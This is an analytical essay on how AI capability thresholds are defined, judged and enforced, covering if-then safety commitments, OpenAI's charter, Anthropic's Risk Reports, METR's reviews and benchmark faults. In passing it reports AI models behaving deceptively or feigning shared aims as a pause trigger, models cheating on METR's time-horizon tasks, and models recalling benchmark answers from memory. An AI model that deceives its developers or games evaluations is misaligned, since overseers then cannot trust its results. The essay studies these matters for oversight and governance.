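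If a company announces AGI and no attack follows, that does not show the threat model was wrong. The system may lack the relevant skill, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. If someone attempts such an attack only about once a decade, we should expect a given year to pass without one even if the threat model is correct.

Loud claims that AGI has arrived can therefore breed complacency, as Todd feared, but so can denials. Someone who hears that AGI is decades away, or that the idea is incoherent, may assume that dangerous abilities are just as far off, although OpenAI's models have already broken into another company. In both cases, people treat a claim about the word "AGI" as information about how dangerous AI systems are. These effects are plausible, but showing how common they are would take research on public attitudes.

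### Promises of the form "if this, then that"

An if-then commitment is a promise based on a threat model. If an AI model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if they aren't ready. In Karnofsky's example, a developer may release the weapons adviser only in a form that reliably keeps a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

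People can agree on such a promise without agreeing about when the capability will arrive, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect the capability next year get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive have to accept little more than some testing. But the disagreement can return once a model does well on the tests, because the two sides then have to decide whether it has the capability. The Carnegie Endowment paper anticipated some of this and recommended a safety margin.

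Karnofsky later decided the problem was worse than he had thought. By then he worked at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its safety policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach before they imposed serious risks, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now expects the ambiguity that Anthropic found in biology, which he calls a "grey zone", to last a long time.

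People can also get used to each new capability and never feel that a line has been crossed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes acting on the triggers we would have written in 2020. One of its examples is pausing if AI appears to behave deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, so companies should pause.

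This is a useful check on gradual drift. But the essay's author chose the triggers after seeing what the models did, and "what looks like deceptive behaviour" is broad enough to cover a chatbot pretending to know a book. Someone writing a binding rule in 2020 would have had good reason to define that trigger more narrowly.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter contains an if-then commitment that depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise dates from 2018 and was still in the charter in June 2026, after the company's 2025 restructuring.

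OpenAI used to cite this promise as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise also had some legal backing, because the operating agreement from before the restructuring, quoted in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

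The suggested trigger has a probability and a deadline, but it doesn't specify whose estimate counts. If a rival's researchers put its chance of success at 70% and OpenAI's researchers put it at 40%, the charter provides no way to choose between the two estimates. OpenAI could also decide that the rival isn't safety-conscious enough to qualify. "Success" means building AGI, so every dispute about "most economically valuable work" also applies to the trigger.

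Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against the restructuring, quotes Altman as saying that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". Someone could cite this forecast to argue that the trigger has been met, but it doesn't establish that any particular project has met it. Although "probably" means better than even, a presidential term is four years, and he didn't say that a rival would develop AGI first. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named a project that has met the condition.

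If Brockman is right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's promise has lapsed without OpenAI ever having to keep it, because it covers a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. If he is wrong, the promise still applies, and rivals are presumably closer to AGI than they have ever been. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI's launch materials didn't show how Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI therefore hasn't shown that, under that definition, it is free of the promise.

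It is also unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep its promise to step aside for a rival. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that the principles Altman published in April 2026 leave this promise out, and calls the change a "180-degree shift". Leaving a promise out of a new document doesn't cancel it, especially when the old document is still on the company's website. But in the new principles Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and he could have done that here by adding one sentence on whether the earlier promise still holds.

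### How likely does a crossing have to be?

A simple calculation can show when precautionary activation is worthwhile. As an illustration, suppose that safeguards cost C and are fully effective, and that a model which has crossed the threshold causes a loss of L without them. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, the expected loss without safeguards is pL. The safeguards are worth applying when

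pL > C, which means p > C/L

The table uses invented values of C = 1 and L = 50, which put the break-even point at 2%.

| Probability of a crossing | Cost with safeguards | Expected loss without them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | Go without |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 20% | 1 | 10 | Apply them |
| 95% | 1 | 47.5 | Apply them |

A company that waits for 95% certainty would still have no safeguards at 20%, so it would accept an expected loss of 10 to avoid spending 1 on safeguards. Its rule would make sense only if the safeguards cost 95% as much as the harm. Criminal courts demand near certainty because imprisoning an innocent person is terrible, and putting an unnecessary filter on a chatbot is a much less serious mistake.

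In this example, many disputes about whether the model has crossed the threshold don't affect whether to use the safeguards. An evaluator who puts the probability of a crossing at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 90% should both want them. They would disagree about the safeguards only if one of them put the probability below 2% or disputed the costs.

### The case against acting early

The 2% figure depends on the assumptions that the safeguards are cheap, that they work completely, and that an unnecessary warning does no further damage. Opponents of early action can dispute all three.

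False alarms do happen. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 because of worries about misuse. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports that Altman now considers those worries overblown, though he credits the episode with leading to OpenAI's strategy of releasing AI in stages. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, that is a further cost. Call it F. Safeguards are then worth applying when

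p > (C + F)/(L + F)

With F = 10, the break-even point rises from 2% to about 18%. A company at 20% is just above that, so it should still act. Karnofsky thinks F would be high for a company that slowed down alone in the grey zone, because others would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

Competition further weakens the case for a pause, which prevents less harm if rivals carry on. If a measure with cost C prevents only a fraction e of a loss L, the break-even point, ignoring false alarms, is C/(eL). Suppose a pause costs 5 and prevents a tenth of a loss of 50, because competitors soon release similar models. Then the break-even point is 5/(0.1 × 50) = 1, so the pause would gain nothing even if the company were certain that its model had crossed. The Carnegie paper suggested escape clauses that would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who ignored such commitments was close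 to building a more capable model.

A harsh consequence can also distort the ruling that triggers it. Karnofsky writes that while Anthropic's promise to pause was in force, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable rulings. He is a safety adviser at the company and wanted the policy changed, so he isn't neutral, but his account is more believable because it is unflattering to his employer.

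Withdrawing a promise damages credibility too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi asks how far Anthropic broke its word. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Another cites the Carnegie paper as evidence that Karnofsky has been inconsistent. This criticism is partly fair, since he wrote in 2024 that a developer without adequate safeguards shouldn't release such a model, and he now says that commitments to pause alone were never a good idea. But the paper also included the escape clauses and warned that voluntary promises were unlikely to keep risks low.

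These objections count much more against an early pause than against early safeguards. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks it worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The safeguards for the higher thresholds were not achievable soon without something like a pause, and he says staff preparing for them felt they could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope. It can therefore be reasonable to turn on a filter even when a crossing is fairly unlikely, but to want much stronger evidence before stopping development.

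### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The calculation above depends on how much harm a crossing would do, which a capability threshold does not specify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might specify, for example, how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of damage.

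Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk of death a plant poses to an individual member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Risk thresholds concern what people actually care about, and a regulator can use the same scale for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also make a company choose an acceptable level of risk before it sees an estimate, so it can't decide afterward that the number is fine. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely that is, and that this can make capability thresholds too strict.

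Invented numbers can show how the two kinds of threshold fit together. Suppose that someone tries to make a biological weapon with a model's help about once every ten years, and that the model gives them a 10% chance of success, as in Karnofsky's example. The risk is then

0.1 attempts per year × 0.1 chance of success = 1% per year

If society will accept a risk of at most 0.1% per year, a capability threshold at a 10% chance of success is too lax and should be lowered to 1%. But if screening DNA orders would stop nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk at the original threshold falls from 1% to 0.1% per year, and that threshold is strict enough. Karnofsky writes that "No AI risk is only about AI," and the right capability threshold likewise depends partly on facts about the world outside the model.

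Nobody knows how much a given model adds to the annual risk of an attack. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. Two experts who can't agree on whether a model would help a novice are unlikely to agree on whether it adds 0.05% or 0.5% to that risk. A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce an estimate just below the limit.

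Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise risk above that limit, and base its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. While risk estimates remain unreliable, risk thresholds would inform these decisions but not settle them. For instance, if an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. These steps suit a doubtful case because they are much less burdensome than a pause.

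Anthropic's 2026 policy also moves towards judging risk directly. The company plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall risk and explain how its models' capabilities, its threat models and its safeguards fit together. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in these reports, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to pause. He is probably right, but when Anthropic announced the reports, it didn't name a level of risk at which it would have to stop. It could therefore report honestly that the risk had risen and then decide that the new level was acceptable, which a risk threshold is supposed to prevent.

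## Who should decide whether a level has been reached?

Anthropic judges its own models in its Risk Reports, and OpenAI does the same under its framework. The decision could instead be made by an evaluator that the developer hires or gives access to its models, a panel of experts, a state-licensed auditor, a government testing institute or a regulator.

A good adjudicator has access to the model, can interpret the evidence, and gains nothing from either answer. It also has to rule before the next model makes the question obsolete, and somebody has to act on the ruling. The table gives rough ratings on these criteria.

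| Adjudicator | Access | Competence | Independence | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | High | Low | Hours or days | Full |
| Evaluator it hires or admits | What the developer allows | High | Partial, since it needs the next invitation | Weeks or months | Can publish, within limits |
| Expert panel | Depends on its terms | High, but part-time | Depends on who picks the members | Weeks or months | What a contract or law gives it |
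| Licensed auditor | Can be set by law | Better on procedures than on capabilities | Weaker if the company pays | Often yearly | Can refuse to certify |
| Government institute | Usually by agreement | High if it can hire | Good towards companies, less so towards ministers | Weeks | Usually none |
| Regulator | Can demand it | Often has to borrow it | Good towards companies, less so towards ministers | Slow | Can give orders and impose fines |

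An independent institute's weaknesses are easier to fix than a developer's. A law can give the institute access to a model, and a bigger budget can buy it expertise, but nothing will make a developer indifferent to its own revenue. That is a reason to start with an independent body and give it what it lacks. Two announcements from September 2026 show what the public gets when a developer certifies itself.

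### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal "according to our measurements". By "research intern", OpenAI meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade".

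OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once.

That doesn't refute the claim, because the definition allows human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help is too much. The figure on human help also covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take several days.

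OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 60 clearly succeed, 15 clearly fail and 25 are unclear. The published success rate would be 60/75, or 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise because they have learned what agents are good at.

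OpenAI reported that its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Outsiders could read the definition and the totals, but they couldn't regrade any tasks without the records. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, and it wants the law to require companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. The answer had few consequences this time because reaching the "research intern" milestone didn't trigger any safeguards. OpenAI had a reason to report success because it had a public deadline to meet. With a safety threshold, a company usually has a reason to report that it hasn't reached the level.

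### Claude grades Claude

Eleven days later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work, AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at AL5.

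Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. The line between "large portions" and "most" is vague enough that a generous grader could rate work too high. Suppose 20% of the work is really at AL4 and 70% at AL3. If the model mistook one AL3 task in ten for AL4 and made no other errors, the measured share at AL4 would be 27%.

The increase is better supported than the level. If the same error had been present in February and at least a tenth of the work was then at AL3, the index would have shown at least 1% at AL4. Claude was probably collaborating on more than a tenth of the work, so a constant bias of this size is unlikely. This argument fails if Anthropic used a different model to rate the later work, or if the later tasks were harder to classify.

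Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could produce the same index from its own data, with third parties to validate it. For now, outsiders can check the scale but not the 26% score. Validating the score needn't be difficult, since outside raters could grade a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and 400 tasks would be enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points.

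### What METR learned from the inside

Anthropic has let METR examine some of its other claims about automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of fewer than twenty people. METR based its own conclusion partly on newer evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

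An evaluator with no power to overrule a company can therefore still catch its mistakes, but METR needed access to nonpublic information to do so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on evidence from an earlier review, for which Anthropic had supplied a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from a public report.

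In November, METR questioned one of Anthropic's rulings. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told METR with what it told the public. In its public report, released in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but when the threshold is two, readers also need to know that the estimate is almost two and might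 be too low.

Access also mattered because some of the evidence came from models Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. He adds that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. Competent people therefore changed their view once they saw inside the company.

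METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. These terms were better than those it had in June, when OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. But the public still can't follow most of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

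McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to show it to only one outside group, because a government institute could review METR's reasoning under the same confidentiality.

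METR was also slow by the industry's standards. It published its opinion of the July models 16 weeks after the date in question, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more.

METR's opinion did not settle anything either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She thinks Anthropic has already met it. The filing's wording may reflect three more months of progress since August, or the fact that investors can sue over misleading statements. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy, but Anthropic would still decide whether it had reached the threshold.

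### Who can overrule a developer?

Hardly anyone outside a company can rule on one of its safety thresholds. The table covers the main arrangements and proposals.

| Arrangement | Rule or only report? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews | Report | The company controls access and can redact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Report | Companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Report, as far as the pledges go | The companies can change the terms |
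| US government review before release | Report | Voluntary, and not a clearance |
| White House accord | Report, through an outside auditor | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably only report | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Certify a developer | The developer could choose not to apply |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Neither. It would register auditors | Regulates auditors, not AI models |
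| European Commission | Rule, on the AI Act's own categories | Can evaluate a model only once it is on the market |

The Commission comes closest to being an adjudicator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which let it evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It can also designate a model as posing "systemic risk" if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission, but the Commission makes the decision.

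This is a ruling on a capability level, but not on one that OpenAI or Anthropic defined. The Commission could find that a model poses a systemic risk without deciding whether it is Critical under OpenAI's framework. Constantin points out that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the Commission could test it, which is a serious gap if the threat is AI that speeds up AI research.

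The US government reviews some models before release, but it doesn't decide whether they can be released. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters that the government had requested no changes, but Constantin notes that the review is voluntary and expressly not a clearance for release. The UK AI Security Institute likewise tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release.

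Embedded evaluators could fix the problem of access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations and show them roughly what it shows its own employees. OpenAI has pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could also work much faster than METR, whose November assessment was a separate project. But access to the evidence doesn't give them a say in whether a level has been reached. It would help if each company also promised to publish their verdict next to its own, including any disagreement.

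The White House accord, which Trump and six technology chiefs signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Auditors are well suited to checking whether a company followed its own rules, and could discover, for example, that it had skipped a required test. But an accountant's training doesn't help in judging whether a model that passed the test is dangerous.

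Two California bills address who the auditors would be. As proposed in 2025, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to identify, but companies that can choose among several certifiers may prefer the most lenient.

Even a binding ruling may have less effect than it appears to. After OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing used by Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59% the following week. According to OpenAI, increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. The shift was lawful and perhaps harmless, but a regulator that restricts a single model should expect the company to use the computing for something else.

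### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their models best because they have the training records, the failed experiments and the staff who can interpret them. They can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. An outside panel might have taken longer because its members would have had to sign confidentiality agreements first. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Huang think companies can pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

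Developers don't always rule in their own favour. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though the evidence was open to dispute. And if a regulator took control after every worrying result, staff might run fewer tests or write less down.

Most of these advantages depend on information that companies could share. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic could be interpreted in several plausible ways, but Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Speed is a good reason to let developers act first, but not to let them make the final decision. The worry about discouraging tests is more serious, and the best response is to make the tests compulsory and let outsiders see the results as they come in.

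A company's good behaviour in one case is also weak evidence about the next. Ruling that Astra was Critical delayed some work and added to OpenAI's costs, but the company still released the model within a month. Nobody has yet seen a developer rule against itself when it meant permanently giving up a leading product.

The developer and an outsider could both judge whether a level has been reached. Suppose each would miss 30% of real crossings and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

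| Who can trigger the threshold | Chance of missing a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either of them | 9% | 19% |
| Only both together | 51% | 1% |

Letting either the developer or an outside evaluator declare that a level has been reached makes sense for safeguards that impose little burden. The case for requiring both to agree is stronger for a long pause, but that would let the developer veto a pause it didn't want. A regulator could decide when the two disagree. A second opinion is less useful if both rely on the same flawed test, so the outside evaluator should run some tests of its own.

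### Who should write the definition?

An independent adjudicator may still have to apply a definition that the developer wrote. Aguilera Briones argues that publics need some control over the definitions too. He calls this control "definitional sovereignty" and divides it into three powers: writing a definition, certifying whether a system meets it, and revising it under public accountability.

He calls those who hold these powers definition-makers, and those who live with the results definition-takers. A few AI companies, powerful governments and standards bodies are makers, while most countries are takers. His main example is Latin America, where nineteen countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of investment in AI, so they have little influence over the thresholds that AI companies set. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their contract when its AGI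 clause stopped suiting them, but a country that uses their products had no part in the negotiation.

In OpenAI's safety framework, the financial threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $20 billion cyberattack would fall far short of that, even though $20 billion is more than the yearly output of dozens of countries. The governments of those countries might reasonably want a lower threshold, so it might matter who decides.

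Shared definitions are useful. If every country wrote its own, a developer might have to run two hundred versions of the same test, and nobody could compare the results. Small countries would also have to pay for expertise that they could otherwise borrow. Aguilera Briones replies that he accepts shared standards as long as countries can question them. A country could be what he calls a "contesting taker", which uses an international definition but can document where it fits badly and refuse a revision. It could also help write the standard through an international body.

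This is a sensible compromise, but he makes it sound easier than it is. He thinks the necessary analytical skill is cheaper than computing power, which is probably true for criticising a definition. But to dispute whether a particular model meets the definition, a country also needs access to the model and, judging by METR's work at Anthropic, may need access to unreleased models and internal records. Few countries could get that access alone, so they would do better to share an institute.

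Public control also doesn't guarantee a careful definition. Ghaffary reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A government that wants its companies to win could set a threshold so high that they never reach it. Aguilera Briones accepts that there may be no disinterested party to define AGI, and he discloses that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas. He proposes letting other people challenge whoever writes the definition. That would help against a self-interested ministry as well as a self-interested company, as long as the ministry can't choose who gets to object.

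## Which criteria make these disputes less likely?

Whoever writes the definition of a capability level can prevent many later arguments by settling eight things before anyone tests a model.

| Settle in advance | Dispute this removes | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | What the level covers | *Levels of AGI* doesn't list the tasks a system has to do |
| Comparison group | Whom the model has to match | "Humans" in OpenAI's charter could mean typical workers or experts |
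| Scoring rule | What counts as success | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating |
| Elicitation effort | Whether a low score reflects the model or the testers | At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on one harness and 98% on another |
| Burden of proof | What to conclude from unclear evidence | When unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI assumed that it was High in cybersecurity but that it lacked long-range autonomy |
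| Adjudicator | Whose ruling counts | Nobody had the authority to rule on Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived |
| Date of review | When to judge, and how long a ruling lasts | Sol's best score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 38% in July to 96% in August |
| Revision procedure | Whether a change to the test is a repair or an evasion | Metaculus's weaker AGI question depends on a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019 |

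A threshold should specify what happens when results don't show whether a model has crossed it. People forget this burden of proof more often than any other criterion, although unclear results are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

Companies' own thresholds vary a lot in how much room they leave for dispute. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of the cybersecurity ones. The AI company G42 refers to automating powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage", without specifying who is using the model or what they could have done without it. Amazon specifies a user with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking and a comparison with other publicly available tools. Magic,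 which makes coding models, gives more detail. One part of its threshold is met if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. If Magic replaced "substantial" with a percentage and named the kind of infrastructure, testers could try to build a replica and run the experiment.

More precise criteria don't always make disputes less likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks OpenAI down partly because its definition of severe harm doesn't specify how many thousands of deaths it means. No test of a model could tell 3,000 expected deaths from 6,000, so an exact figure would settle few arguments. The paper's better criticism is that OpenAI doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

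### Rewriting "AI can replace a researcher"

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI greatly speeds up AI research, and someone proposes the threshold "AI can replace a researcher". One reader pictures a graduate student running someone else's experiments, while another pictures a professor choosing what a whole laboratory works on. The government could fix this in eight steps, using invented numbers:

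1. Choose the tasks. An outside institute draws 100 at random from AI companies' records, all of which took junior staff two to five days, and keeps them private.
2. Choose the people. Researchers with one to three years' experience do the same tasks with the same instructions, tools and deadline.
3. Write the scoring rule. Three experts compare each pair of results without knowing which is the AI's, and a majority decides whether the AI's work is at least as good. The AI fails a task if it cheats or a person helps it. The level is a true success rate of 50% on tasks like these.
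4. Fix the elicitation effort. Four engineers get two weeks and $200,000 to improve the system's performance on practice tasks, and they may fine-tune it or build software for it.
5. Assign the burden of proof. With only 100 tasks, a score of 43 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 33% to 53%. Because this threshold triggers safeguards, the developer has to show that its system is below 50%. The highest score that would show this with 95% confidence is 40, so the level counts as reached at 41.
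6. Name the adjudicator. The institute runs the test and rules within 30 days.
7. Set the dates. The institute tests each new system before the developer uses it internally, and repeats the test every three months with the latest techniques.
8. Say how the test can change. The institute may drop a task only if reviewers who haven't seen any system's results find it faulty, and it must then rescore every earlier system. It writes a harder test when scores pass 90, but the new test can't cancel an old ruling.

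The threshold then reads:

> A system reaches this level if its unaided work is at least as good as that of researchers with one to three years' experience on at least 41 of 100 private tasks. Four engineers spend two weeks preparing the system before the test. The tasks come from AI companies' records and took junior staff two to five days each. Three experts judge the work blind. The institute rules within 30 days and repeats the test every three months.

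Two people working independently from this text and the same test records would nearly always reach the same verdict. Without the fifth step, they could have disagreed about any score from 41 to 59, because a score in that range doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 50%. The government could also use this range by requiring safeguards at 41 and ordering a pause only at 60.

The strangers could still argue about a close result. A different panel of experts might have preferred the human's work on three more tasks, which would lower the result from 42 to 39. The budget sets how long the engineers work but not how good they are. Company records may also leave out work that nobody wrote down as a task, such as noticing that a colleague's surprising result is a bug.

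They could also disagree about whether a system that passes can replace a researcher. It might do well on every five-day task and still be bad at choosing which question to study next, which the test doesn't measure. The institute should therefore announce only that a system matched junior researchers on 41 short tasks. If a minister then tells reporters that AI can replace researchers, the original argument will start again.

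### Grading the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones has proposed a way to check a definition of AGI before anyone relies on it. His framework, DAF-AGI, grades a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the outcome?
- Does it require ability across very different fields, using a list that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results? Requiring the system to handle tasks it wasn't prepared for also earns a high grade.
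- Does it specify whether the system has to set its own goals? Either answer earns a high grade, but silence doesn't.
- Does it give a precise standard or comparison group?
- Will the same rule give comparable verdicts over time, with a record of any changes and no changes after the results are known?

A separate governance audit records who wrote the definition, who can revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, who gains from a verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal. The audit has no grades, because someone with an interest in the answer may still have written a good definition. Aguilera Briones also refuses to combine the five grades into a total.

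He tried the framework on five definitions, one of which he put together himself from common claims about matching people at cognitive tasks.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
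| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of the definitions earned a high grade for stability. The one in the top row has the worst grades, and it is the only one under which he could certify the claim that AGI had arrived. Anyone making that claim can choose the tasks and the people after seeing what the system is good at.

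The work is a preprint, and its author assigned the grades himself. Nobody has independently tested whether other people would assign the same ones, and he admits that the work shows plausibility rather than validity. Some of his grades are easy to dispute. He gives *A Definition of AGI* a high grade for testability because it draws on standard psychological tests. But two graders can reach different totals for the same model, so "partial" looks more accurate by his own rule.

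The framework is still useful as a checklist, but it needs additions for safety thresholds because none of its five criteria covers how hard testers tried to elicit a capability or who bears the burden of proof. He acknowledges that a definition meant to trigger precautions should tolerate more false alarms than one meant to settle whether AGI has arrived.

### Faulty tests

Even a well-written threshold can rely on a bad test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model has to fix a bug, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having engineers remove the faulty problems from an earlier benchmark.

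OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name failed. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the instructions didn't mention.

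That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could solve none of them without having seen the answers, the highest score it could get without them would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If a policy had set its threshold at 85%, a model could have been excellent at programming and still not reached it, while a weaker model that had seen the answers might have passed. This was a realistic possibility, because OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

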